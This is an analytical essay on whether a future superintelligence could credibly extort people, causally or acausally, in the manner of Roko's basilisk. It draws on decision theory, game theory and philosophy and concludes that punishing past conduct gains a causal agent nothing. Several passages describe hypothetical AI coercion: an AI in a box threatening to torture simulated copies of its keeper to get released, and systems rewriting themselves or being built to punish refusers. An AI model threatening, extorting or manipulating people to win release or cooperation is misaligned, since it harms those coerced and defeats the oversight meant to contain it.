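# Whether a superintelligence could make credible threats by causal means alone

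## The question and where it came from

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. A user called Roko proposed the thought experiment on the web forum LessWrong in 2010. It is also named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly put a person at risk.

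Most of the debate has centered on an unusual theory of rational choice, under which a future system and a person living today can affect each other's decisions without the system causing anything in the past. A simpler version doesn't need that theory. Someone builds the system, and it searches physical records such as emails, bank transfers and old forum posts, finds the people who did not help, and harms them. Whether this version could amount to a threat that anyone has reason to obey is a separate question, with arguments on both sides.

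### Roko's argument and its reception

The original argument draws on two ways of making decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses an act by the effects it would cause. A voter who follows this theory concludes that her ballot will almost certainly change nothing, and stays at home if it is raining. An agent that reasons acausally also considers how its decision correlates with decisions it cannot cause, including past ones. A voter who reasons this way notes that thousands of people with her opinions and temperament face the same choice, and that some of them posted their ballots last week. She expects their choices to match hers, so she counts their votes along with her own, even though her vote causes none of theirs, and goes out in the rain.

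LessWrong's article on the episode uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the difference. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Against an opponent who chooses independently, defecting pays more whatever the opponent does. An exact copy of a player makes the same choice as that player, so both get $10 or both get $1, and cooperating looks better. Under causal decision theory, a player should still defect against the copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, under which two players cooperate if both follow it and both know that they do.

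Roko saw that the same reasoning might support blackmail. In LessWrong's illustration, Alice lives now and Bob will exist later. Bob is programmed to produce things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read his program and is certain that he will exist, so she feels pressure from his demand before he exists. If Bob follows causal decision theory, the pressure disappears. By the time he can reward or punish her, Alice has already made her only decision, so he would regard punishment as a waste of resources, and she can see this in his program. If Bob reasons acausally, he can treat Alice's accurate knowledge of him as a link between her decision and his, which may give him a reason to punish her.

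In his July 2010 post, Roko applied this to a benevolent superintelligence. Such a system would want to exist as early as possible because of the good it could do. A commenter in a later LessWrong thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, estimated that each day of earlier arrival would save about 150,000 lives. Roko suggested that the system might therefore have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers to the survival of humanity) but gave less than all of their disposable income to the cause. Fear of punishment would increase donations, which would make a good outcome more likely. He thought the system would particularly target people who had considered the argument, since they could better simulate its reasoning. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many later readers missed that conclusion, and editors of the website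 RationalWiki thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme when he was criticising it.

Forum readers objected that the system would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. Once it exists, the decisions it would punish have already been made, so hurting people for them would use up resources without advancing its plans. Yudkowsky restated this point in 2014. LessWrong reports that users broadly rejected Roko's argument at the time and have grown more sceptical since. This is the forum's own account of its members, written after years of ridicule, and there was little public discussion to check it against because Yudkowsky had deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked.

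The ban made the idea famous. *Slate* ran an article on it in 2014, and the webcomic xkcd published the strip *AI-Box Experiment* on 21 November of that year. The worry also persisted on the forum itself. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post offering reassurance to anxious readers, about once a month the moderators hear from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it.

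### Two exchanges that dropped the acausal part

The strip shows a man opening a box that holds a superintelligent AI. The joke about the basilisk is in the caption attached to the image, which is reproduced in explain xkcd's *1450*, a reader-written commentary. The speaker claims to be working on a superintelligence that will torment forever everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". The threat is entirely causal, since a person with a grudge builds a machine to punish certain people and it then does so.

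LessWrong readers had a similar thought in the comments on the strip. One had proposed telling the basilisk story with rewards instead of torture, and another asked why the AI would give the rewards once it had already received the help. A commenter named DanArmak then asked, "Why is this acausal?" He imagined buying shares in a company that builds an AI whose work enriches the shareholders. He would contribute earlier and collect later, which is ordinary cause and effect. Similarly, if he expected somebody to build an AI that would conquer the world and give all its wealth to its builders, he would want to be one of them, for the usual reason that the expected payoff is higher. The reasoning has the same form if the AI tortures everyone who stayed out instead of just denying them the wealth.

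Another commenter, JoshuaFox, replied that a legal system enforces the shareholder's claim and so binds the company in advance, but that the basilisk story has no such enforcement. A system that nobody has built yet cannot bind itself to repay anyone. Once it exists, the favour is "past and gone", and repaying it would use resources for no benefit. JoshuaFox thought the answer had to come from acausal trade, in which two parties who can model each other closely each do what the other wants. He conceded that this holds strictly only with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, and that any real case rests on many assumptions about how well each side can model the other. DanArmak still saw no need for acausal trade, since builders could design the reward or punishment into the system as they would any other function of a tool, though he added that he had no strong reason to expect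 anyone to build such a thing.

DanArmak was right that the story can be told causally, because the sequence of contributing, building and rewarding doesn't require any influence backwards in time. JoshuaFox's objection was that this account doesn't explain why the system would reward or punish anyone when the time came.

The same suggestion came up again years later, after large language models had arrived. A LessWrong user asked the forum for a single clear argument that acausal extortion does not work, one more persuasive than the usual reasons for ignoring a stranger who promises vast rewards for a small payment. One respondent described a contest among human builders, with systems that "could just look at the physical world once they are built", and saw no essential role for acausal coordination in it. The questioner objected that a superintelligence would predictably want people to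 have hastened its creation. The reply was that such a preference does not imply extortion. This seems correct, because an agent can be glad to exist and wish it had existed sooner without having any use for hurting those who were slow to help.

The two also disagreed about how much depends on someone actually building the system. The answerer argued that if nobody does, the basilisk is just one of countless imaginable beings, each with its own demands, and there is no reason to obey it over the others. The questioner expected somebody to build it. The answerer replied that, in that case, its existence would be a far more serious matter than any acausal blackmail it might practise in the abstract.

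The questioner later defended the acausal version at length in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. Even in that version, the system's search for its victims begins in the physical world. It might analyse the planet on which it arose and scan the internet for evidence of people who had thought about it and defied it. Both versions can therefore use the same search. But the motive for punishing comes from acausal reasoning, so a purely causal account needs another source for it.

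### Threats, credibility and time

A threat is a statement or expectation that someone will suffer harm if they do not do what the threatener demands. A car park sign warning that the owner tows cars without a ticket is a threat. It also includes a promise, usually unstated, that cars with a ticket will not be towed. Without this promise, called the assurance, a threat gives nobody a reason to comply. A superintelligence that harms those who did not help to build it and spares those who did is an extortion system.

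A threat is credible if its target has good reason to think the threatener would carry it out. When parents tell children quarrelling in the back seat that they will turn the car round and cancel the holiday, the threat is hardly credible, because the parents want the holiday too. The difficulty comes after the target refuses, when the demand has already failed and carrying out the punishment would also hurt the threatener.

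Parents who expect another ten years of car journeys might still turn round, to get quiet on later trips. Whether follow-through makes sense therefore depends on what the punisher can still influence. Past conduct means what people did before the system existed, which it can no longer affect, and future conduct means what they do once it exists and can speak to them. Roko's argument concerns only past conduct. It also requires more of the target than an ordinary threat does, because no system exists yet to state the demand, so people have to work out for themselves what one would want of them.

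A reader using the name TomR made much the same distinction in October 2019, in the discussion attached to LessWrong's article. He wrote that the usual refutation depends on the gap in time. Without that gap, an AI with utilitarian aims would face living opponents whom it might have reason to act against. His example was self-driving cars. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, so a system that halved the toll would save over 600,000. He asked why such an AI would not eliminate 100,000 dissenters a year if they stood in the way.

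TomR's case gives a system a causal reason to harm people, but that harm is not yet a threat. Killing opponents removes an obstacle even if nobody hears of it, whereas a threat works only if people hear it and change what they do. Punishing past conduct does neither by itself. A campaigner who retired years before the system was switched on is no longer in its way, and a threat cannot change what she already did. TomR allowed for one exception, in which a system establishes its credibility by punishing people who failed to help in the past, in order to change how others behave in the future.

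### Two conditions

Simple arithmetic captures the position of someone deciding whether to comply. Let q be the chance that somebody builds the extortion system. If it exists, let p₁ be the chance that it punishes a person who refused and p₀ the chance that it punishes a person who complied. D is the harm the punishment does, and c is the cost of complying, in money, time or conscience. A person who refuses faces an expected loss of qp₁D. A person who complies pays c and still faces an expected loss of qp₀D. Complying is the better choice if

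q(p₁ − p₀)D > c

This is the compliance condition. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts q at 1 in 100, p₁ at 0.5 and p₀ at 0.1, regards the punishment as equivalent to losing $10 million, and would lose $30,000 by complying. The left side is then $40,000, so complying is worthwhile. If p₀ rises to 0.3, because the system might overlook the contribution or not care about it, the left side falls to $20,000 and refusing is better. If p₁ and p₀ are equal, the left side is zero however terrible the punishment is.

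That last result matters because the fear of the basilisk usually rests on the size of D. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that a person who gave the basilisk a probability of only 0.1% and ignored it would come to regret underrating the risk. A large enough D can make up for a very small q, but not for the lack of any difference in how the system treats people who refused and people who complied.

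The formula holds q fixed whatever the person does. This is close enough for a small donor, but a leading researcher whose help made the system noticeably more likely would also raise her own chance of suffering under it (unless p₀ were zero) and everyone else's.

Under the other condition, the punishment condition, the system punishes only if its gain from punishing exceeds its loss, k. The gain includes anything the system values, even punishment for its own sake if its design or training gave it that aim. The loss includes energy, computing time and any resistance the punishment provokes. For a superintelligence, k might be very small, but the system still wouldn't punish if it gained nothing by doing so.

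The two conditions are linked through p₁. Someone who understands that the system would gain nothing from punishing has no reason to set p₁ above p₀, so the compliance condition fails for any c above zero. But one condition can hold without the other, because the compliance condition depends on what people believe and the punishment condition on what the system would actually gain. For example, a frightened person may give money to avert a punishment that no system would carry out.

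If somebody does build the system, a threat by causal means alone needs four further things, and losing any one of them is enough to undo it:

- *A reason to follow through.* After a refusal, the system must gain more than k by punishing.
- *A way to identify people.* It must be able to tell those who refused from those who helped, using whatever traces they left. Mistakes lower p₁ and raise p₀.
- *A means of punishing.* It must have the power to do serious harm to the people it has identified, or to something they care about. Some versions of the story have it torture simulations of them, which leaves open whether the original person suffers anything.
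- *The sparing of those who complied.* It must leave them unharmed, and they must have had grounds to expect this when they made their choice.

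## Why punishing past conduct gains a causal agent nothing

Suppose somebody has built the system and it follows causal decision theory. It knows from its records exactly who refused to help, and it has the power to hurt them. Whether it would punish them depends on what it would gain by doing so.

### A game with two moves

A person moves first and either helps to build the system or refuses. Other people will finish it whatever she does, but her help would make it arrive earlier. The system moves second and either punishes her or leaves her alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping lowers her payoff by 2 and being punished lowers it by 20. Her help raises the system's payoff by 10, and punishing her lowers it by 1.

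| Person | System | Person's payoff | System's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Leaves her alone | −2 | 10 |
| Helps | Punishes | −22 | 9 |
| Refuses | Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Punishes | −20 | −1 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working from the last move back to the first. If she has refused, the system gets −1 by punishing her and 0 by leaving her alone, so it leaves her alone. If she has helped, it gets 9 by punishing her and 10 by leaving her alone, so it again leaves her alone. She can work this out before she moves, so she compares −2 for helping with 0 for refusing, and refuses. The threat fails, although the system would have gained 10 if she had believed it.

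A worse punishment would not change this. If she stood to lose 20 million instead of 20, the system's own payoffs would stay the same, and it would still not punish her.

In another pair of strategies, she helps, and the system plans to punish her only if she refuses. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing strategy alone. She does better by helping than by being punished, and the system loses nothing by having the plan, because it never has to carry it out if she helps. Game theorists still discard this equilibrium, because it relies on a punishment that the system would not carry out if she refused. They call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it includes no plans that a player would not carry out, and in the only one here she refuses and the system does nothing.

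Punishment can pass this test when it recovers something. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a game with the roles reversed, in which an AI that cares nothing for human welfare wants zinc that humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing or pay for a sanction that takes the zinc back and penalises the AI. The sanction is credible only if it costs them less than letting the theft stand. If the theft costs them 5 and the sanction costs 1, they will impose it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc.

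Nothing in the basilisk story corresponds to the zinc. The system cannot get back the time it lost through a person's refusal, whatever it does to her. It could seize the money she failed to donate, but it would have just as much reason to seize the remaining savings of people who did donate.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2014 comments, Yudkowsky called the lack of incentive to punish past conduct the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's basilisk. He added that causal decision theory formalizes this objection, since "the future cannot be the cause of the past".

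Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft guide to a family of rival theories, explains how a causal agent predicts what an act would achieve. The agent imagines the world exactly as it was up to the moment of choice, changes only the choice, and follows the consequences forward. A system deciding in 2045 whether to punish a woman who gave nothing in 2025 would therefore imagine two worlds with the same history. In both, she kept her money and the system arrived on the same day. The only difference is that in one of them the system then uses energy to hurt her.

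Punishing her gains the system nothing even if it is unsure what she did. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, explains that a causal agent holds fixed the probability of everything its act cannot influence. Suppose the records are incomplete and the system puts the chance that she helped at 60%. If her help would have been worth 10 and punishing her would lose the system 1, it expects 6 if it leaves her alone and 5 if it punishes her, because the 60% is the same either way. An agent that reasoned acausally might raise that figure, taking its own readiness to punish refusers as evidence that she had foreseen it and helped. Carlsmith thinks causal decision theory is mistaken, but his account of how its followers choose doesn't depend on that.

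The same reasoning explains why Bob, the later agent in LessWrong's illustration, cannot blackmail Alice if he follows causal decision theory. The acausal threat requires Alice to know Bob's program in detail. But if Bob is a causal agent, the better she understands his program, the surer she is that he won't punish her for keeping her money.

Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter for every kind of agent. Many philosophers dislike the conclusion that two rational players must defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and have proposed theories that avoid it. Most of those theories also cast doubt on the claim that an agent has no reason to punish past conduct. But for a system that follows causal decision theory, the objection holds unless punishing brings some gain that the game leaves out.

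### Intending to punish

One natural reply is that the system should decide beforehand to punish anyone who refuses to help. If it sincerely intended to do this, people who knew of its intention would help, and it would rarely have to punish anyone.

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka showed why such an intention is hard to form. A billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether he has the intention. The money will be in his account hours before he is due to drink, and he can keep it without drinking.

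By the afternoon, drinking would only make him ill. He knows this in advance, so at midnight he expects not to drink, which means he does not intend to. Repeating to himself that he will drink does not help. Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives the man a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but he has no reason to drink it. He therefore cannot form the intention at will, just as he cannot choose to believe whatever he likes.

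*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational agents could not form this intention just by deciding to. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He argued that the rational act in the afternoon is the best one compatible with the man's sincere commitment, so the man should drink. By the same reasoning, an agent that benefited from committing to a threat might have reason to carry it out.

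Kavka had made similar points about conditional intentions in an earlier article on deterrence. A threat expresses the conditional intention to punish if the target refuses. In the two-move game, the system can foresee that punishing would leave it with −1 instead of 0, so it has the same difficulty intending to punish as the man has intending to drink.

When the conduct is already past, the system is in an even weaker position than the man in the toxin puzzle. He hears the offer before midnight, when he can still gain by forming the intention to drink. The system comes into existence after the people concerned have made their decisions, so it is like a man who first hears of the offer the following afternoon, when he can still drink the toxin but the bank has already paid or not paid. Even Gauthier's argument gives that man no reason to drink, because he never made a commitment that could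 have earned him the money.

Kavka also ruled out commitment devices, which are arrangements that prevent or penalize backing out of a stated plan. Under the billionaire's contract, the man can't arrange for a hitman to kill him, or for his fortune to go to the political party he likes least, if he fails to drink. A superintelligence would be free to use such devices, but none it set up could affect what people did before it existed.

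### When punishing costs almost nothing

A superintelligence might control so much energy and computing power that hurting one person would use almost none of it. The objection that punishment wastes resources may then seem trivial.

If punishing lowered the system's payoff in the game by a billionth instead of 1, the system would still leave the person alone after a refusal, because minus one billionth is less than the 0 it gets by leaving her alone. It would punish her only if doing so brought some gain that outweighed the loss, though a trivial gain would be enough.

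If punishing her left the system no worse off at all, it would be indifferent between punishing her and not. But it would be equally indifferent about hurting people who had helped, so no one would have grounds for thinking that refusing is more dangerous than helping. In the compliance condition, p₁ would equal p₀ and complying would bring no benefit.

Punishment may also take more resources than it seems to. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that every decision involves a comparison, so the question is how many resources an agent should divert from its other goals. If a system wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, a thousand years of torture would take energy it could have used to make them. The energy needed would also grow with the number of victims, who could include most of humanity, since most people have done nothing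 to help build a superintelligence.

Losing little by punishing doesn't give the system a motive to punish, but it does mean that a weaker motive is enough. If punishing loses the system 1 unit of utility, it needs a gain of more than 1 unit before it will act. If the loss is a billionth of a unit, a very faint preference for seeing refusers suffer would be enough, and so would a tiny improvement in how other people behave.

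### Rewriting itself to keep its threats

An agent that follows causal decision theory can sometimes see that it would do better if it followed a different theory. Arbital illustrates this with a puzzle called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish man is lost in the desert and almost out of water. A driver who is equally selfish, and very good at spotting lies, offers to take him to town if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the promise. If the man is a causal agent, he won't pay once he is in town, because paying would then gain him nothing. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him in the desert.

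If the hitchhiker could rewrite his own mind while still in the desert so that he would keep his word, he would have an ordinary causal reason to do it, because the driver would see the change in his face and take him to town.

A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own program in the same way, to become an agent that carries out its threats. Writers on decision theory call the result "son-of-CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. But a causal agent decides whether to rewrite itself by considering the effects, and rewriting has no effect on decisions that people have already made. For example, the driver might have used a photograph of the hitchhiker a week earlier to decide whether to go and look for him. If the hitchhiker rewrote his own mind now, he would not change the photograph or the driver's decision, and would only commit himself to paying $1,000.

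A reader called dxu made this point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, using Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects a person to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects her to also take an open box containing $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in the closed one. After rewriting itself, the agent would take only the closed box if the predictor made its forecast after the change, but would still take both if the forecast came first, even if the predictor had foreseen the rewriting.

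Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, attributed this to the agent giving no weight, at the moment of rewriting, to events it cannot affect. It will therefore not accept a worse future to improve the past.

Suppose that 1,000 people refused to help before the system existed and that another 1,000 will face its demands afterwards. As in the game, the system gains 10 from each person who helps and loses 1 for each person it punishes. With a rule of punishing everyone in the earlier group, it would lose 1,000 and gain nothing. With a rule of punishing anyone in the later group who refuses, it might persuade 600 people to help, gaining 6,000, and lose 400 by punishing the others. A causal agent would write only the second rule into itself. It would include both only if punishing the earlier group made the later threat more convincing, and then the gain would come from future conduct.

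The relevant test is causal influence, and dates are only a rough guide to it. An early, weaker version of the system might rewrite itself so that it would carry out the punishment, and announce the change while people were still deciding whether to fund its successor. The threat could then affect their decisions, but it would come from a system that already existed.

The reasoning is informal, and people who have discussed it disagree about which successor a causal agent would choose. One suggestion is that it would choose one that takes every correlation into account, old and new, because such an agent would do better in later encounters with predictors. This holds if the predictors revise their forecasts after the change. If they have already acted, taking the old correlations into account only makes the agent worse off, so a causal agent would choose a successor that ignores them if it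 could.

A system might also reason acausally from the start, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. It might then have a motive to punish past conduct, but the threat would no longer work by causal means alone.

### Simulated copies

Another way around the problem is to punish a simulated copy instead of the original person. If the system can simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, a person deciding whether to help cannot be certain that she is the original. She may be a copy running on the system's computers, in which case the system could hurt her a few minutes later by ordinary cause and effect.

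Stuart Armstrong described a compact version of such a threat in a LessWrong post, *The AI in a box boxes you*. An AI confined to a computer has failed to persuade its keeper, Dave, to let it out. It tells him that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him, all in the situation he was in five minutes ago. If a copy refuses to release the AI, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand years of subjective time. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

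*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* gives a philosophical argument for taking the question seriously. Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, a villain on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from a group of philosophers. They have made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, in a replica of his battlestation, and they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. By the same principle, if Dave has a million copies, he should put the chance that he is the original at slightly less than one in a million.

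The principle is disputed. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objected that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Elga was not entirely comfortable with his own conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his own, each facing torture if it *did* surrender. The philosophers could have responded with thousands of brains of their own, and Dr. Evil could then have added millions more.

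Even if Elga is right about the probabilities, Dave still has to ask whether the AI would torture anyone. Elga stipulates that the philosophers in the example never send false or misleading messages. Armstrong asks readers to suppose that Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Both examples therefore assume that the threat would be carried out, which an extortion system would have to establish.

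Without that guarantee, Dave's AI is in the same position as the system in the two-move game. If Dave lets it out, it has no need to torture anybody. If he refuses, hurting the copies will not open the box, and doing so will take computing time that the AI could use to plan its next attempt. The AI doesn't even need to create the copies, because Dave cannot count them.

Yudkowsky made this a general objection in 2014. A blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe its threat without it having to use resources to carry it out. Suppose 1,000 people believe the threat and 700 of them help. If each helper adds 10 units of resources, the system gains 7,000. If each punishment uses 1 unit, punishing the other 300 people would reduce that gain to 6,700. Anyone who understands this needs very good evidence that the system is not bluffing. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody on Earth knew enough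 about a future AI to have such evidence, even if they were trying to get themselves blackmailed. When the conduct is in the past, the system could not even have bluffed, because it did not exist when people made their decisions.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* begins with a version of the argument that relies on probability alone, without blackmail. In this version, people ask themselves whether to do everything they can to create simulated observers who will face the same question and suffer horribly if they answer no. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers this in the world as it appears to be, but almost every observer is considering it in a world where people who answered yes have filled the universe with such simulations. Someone who is considering the question therefore has evidence favoring the second world by a factor of 10,000.

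That factor multiplies whatever odds she started with. If she put the odds against the simulated world at a billion to one, they are now 100,000 to one. Her starting odds should also depend on whether anyone would have a reason to fill a universe with copies and punish them, so the missing motive matters here too. The same factor would also raise the odds of a world in which the simulators punish everyone who answers *yes*. The questioner later doubted the calculation, because on another way of counting, each world contains exactly one observer who is oneself, and the evidence then favours neither world.

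One respondent argued that no rational agent would carry out the punishment without some causal benefit. The questioner replied that the simulator might suspect that it is itself a simulation, and that whoever is running it will punish it for failing to punish others. This is a real causal motive, but it leaves the higher simulator's own motive unexplained. In a chain of simulators, the one at the top has nobody to fear, and if it knows this, it has no reason to punish. The one below it then has nothing to fear either, and so on down the chain. A simulator that could not tell where it stood in the chain might still worry, but it would need some reason to think that those above it punish leniency rather than cruelty.

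### Where a gain could come from

In the two-move game, the system gets −1 if it punishes a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. The threat becomes credible if something makes punishing the better option, or if the system never compares the two. Builders could prevent the comparison by giving the system a fixed rule to punish. Training could leave it with a taste for punishing, and if hurting a refuser were worth 3 to it, the −1 would become 2. Punishing one person might also frighten others into helping later, and the value of their help would count as a gain. Or the system might have arranged earlier to be penalized for backing down, in order to convince people who were still deciding. If the penalty were 5, leaving the refuser alone would give it −5, which is worse than the −1 from punishing her.

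## Builders who design the punishment in

Somebody would have to give the system a fixed rule to punish, and its builders are the obvious people because they exist before it does. They can ask for money or labour, announce that the system they are building will hurt anyone who does not help, and write that rule into its program. When the system later punishes somebody, it carries out a decision its builders made years before.

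The timing differs from Roko's story. If the builders announce the punishment in 2030 and switch the system on in 2040, the system starts too late to prevent a refusal in 2030, but the announcement may prevent it. The builders therefore have an ordinary causal motive to threaten people, though only those who can hear the announcement.

DanArmak, the LessWrong commenter who asked why the basilisk had to be acausal, thought fear could sustain such a project. Each builder would take part because he feared that others would finish the system first and it would punish him. Whether that fear is reasonable depends on how many others are likely to join.

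### When contributing pays

Suppose 100 people have heard the announcement, and contributing costs each of them 1. If at least 40 contribute, the builders finish the system, and everyone who did not contribute loses 10. If fewer contribute, the builders produce nothing and keep the money.

| | At least 40 others contribute | Fewer than 40 others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| She contributes | −1 | −1 |
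| She stays out | −10 | 0 |

A contributor loses 1 whether or not the system is built. Someone who stays out expects to lose 10 times the chance that the others will build it without her. If she puts that chance at 5%, she expects to lose 0.5 by staying out, so she does better to keep her money. At 20% she expects to lose 2, so she does better to contribute. The two choices are equal at 10%. This is the compliance condition with D at 10, c at 1, and a system that punishes every refuser and no contributor.

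Her own contribution decides the outcome only if exactly 39 others contribute. In that case, contributing completes the system she wanted to be safe from, and she would have lost nothing by staying out.

The only stable outcomes are that nobody contributes or that everybody does. If nobody contributes, a person who started would pay 1 towards a system that still lacked 39 supporters. If everybody contributes, a person who stopped would lose 10 instead of 1, because the other 99 would still finish the system. A split such as 60 contributors is unstable because each of the other 40 people would rather pay 1 than lose 10.

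Everyone prefers the outcome in which nobody contributes, but the outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a person thinks each of the other 99 has an independent 30% chance of contributing, the chance that at least 40 will do so is about 2%, and she doesn't contribute. If she raises her estimate to 35%, that chance rises to about 15%, and she contributes. A small change in these expectations could therefore change whether the whole group contributes.

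### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game

The example above is a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because each player's better choice depends on what the others do. The LessWrong respondent who described a contest among human builders thought it was structured like a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does.

The 100 people could escape by promising each other not to contribute, because each has a reason to keep that promise as long as she expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player has a reason to break a promise to cooperate. Even if everyone had already agreed to pay, 61 people who withdrew together would stop the project, and each would save 1.

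The respondent's description does fit a case in which building alone brings a prize. Suppose either of two firms can finish a system by itself at a cost of 1. A firm that builds alone gains 3 from being first, and the other firm loses 10. If both build, neither gets the prize.

| | Other firm builds | Other firm holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds | −1 | 2 |
| Firm holds back | −10 | 0 |

Building is now better whatever the other firm does, yet both firms end up with −1 when they could have had 0. The respondent probably had something like this in mind, and the prize could come from the system DanArmak imagined, which gives all the world's wealth to its builders. The threat alone does not produce the dilemma, because without the prize, a firm that expected the other to hold back would hold back too.

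The same respondent doubted that the contest would ever begin. Before people could feel pressure to join, they would have to agree that any superintelligence they built would punish outsiders. They could build many other kinds, and most people would prefer almost any of those. Agreeing on the punishing design is itself a coordination problem, and hardly anyone has a reason to want it solved.

This is a strong objection to the idea that thousands of strangers might drift into building an extortion system. It is weaker against a single organisation that controls the design and needs nobody else's consent, though an organisation with enough money to finish the system alone would have less need for forced contributions.

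A system that killed everyone, including its builders, would create no contest of this sort. In the example, if the builders succeeded, a contributor would lose 11 and a bystander 10, so contributing would never be the better choice. The respondent inferred that people should find it easier to agree to ban such systems than to ban extortion systems, but thought a ban barely achievable at present because the danger is not obvious to everyone. People who expect a profitable and harmless product do not think they are playing this game.

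### Joining a revolution

*The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) uses the economics of collective action to address a similar question, which is who joins a revolution and why. If rebels replace a bad government with a better one, everybody benefits, including those who stayed at home. One person's help hardly changes the chance of success, so she has little reason to risk her life unless joining brings her a private reward, such as a post in the new government.

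Punishing opponents creates the same kind of incentive. A new regime that confiscates its opponents' land gives people a reason to change sides early, and it gains land to give its supporters. It also has reason to keep its promises to those who fought for it, because otherwise fewer people would take its side in the next crisis. A regime therefore has reason to use rewards and punishments to influence future conduct, whereas a superintelligence might no longer need human supporters once it was running.

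Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, defends one of Tullock's main conclusions, that a population's misery does not indicate how likely it is to overthrow its rulers. What people would gain as a group is a poor guide to what each of them will do. For the same reason, people might not combine to stop an extortion system even if it would make nearly all of them worse off.

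Apolte also argues that Tullock overlooked revolutions that nobody intends, which can happen when each person gives up little by taking part. People might fund an extortion system in the same way. If contributing cost 0.1 instead of 1, a person would do better to contribute once she thought the chance of others finishing the system was above 1 in 100. Many people might contribute to protect themselves, without wanting the system to exist, and together they would pay for it.

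### Giving the decision away

Someone who might be reluctant to carry out a threat can make it more convincing by giving the decision to someone less reluctant. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling notes that extortionists use thugs and sadists as collectors for this reason, and that a government might give authority to a commander known to be eager to fight. In one of Schelling's numerical examples, a player gets 1 if he keeps the final move, but 3 if he hands it to a third party with different preferences, even after paying that party out of his winnings.

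An agent can strengthen a threat through its own incentives or through its instructions. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. A system with a built-in rule would resemble a messenger carrying a final offer. The messenger has no reputation to protect, but if his employer can no longer reach him, nobody can change the offer.

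The arrangement works only if the person who made it cannot easily undo it. Schelling considers a house buyer who bets someone that he won't raise his offer. The bet commits him only as long as the seller cannot get the other bettor to cancel it. Likewise, if the builders of an extortion system kept an off switch, its targets could plead or bargain with them, and everyone would again have to wonder whether the builders wanted the punishment to happen.

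The target must also know about the arrangement and have some evidence that it is real. For example, opening a gun and showing someone the bullets proves that it is loaded, which merely saying so would not.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic punishment in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that for $10 billion a country could bury a device able to kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device, so the president would not have to decide after the attack whether to retaliate by killing everyone.

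Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" comes closer to an extortion system. Its computer would have enough information to follow world affairs. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act, and warn the Soviets that any violation would blow up the world.

Kahn expected the Soviets to respond by rushing to build their own machine and publish their own code. Each code's first paragraph would probably forbid the other side to have such a machine, so the two codes could not both be obeyed. Rival groups of builders could put people in the same position if each group's system punished anyone who had helped the other.

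Kahn's other main objection was lack of control. A coding error could set the device off, and any failure would kill too many people, with no chance for a human to step in. According to Hudson Institute material, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and unlikely to go off by accident. He thought that most decision-makers would rather make large concessions or run a serious risk of surprise attack than buy a doomsday machine, and he was surprised that people rejected the idea so unanimously.

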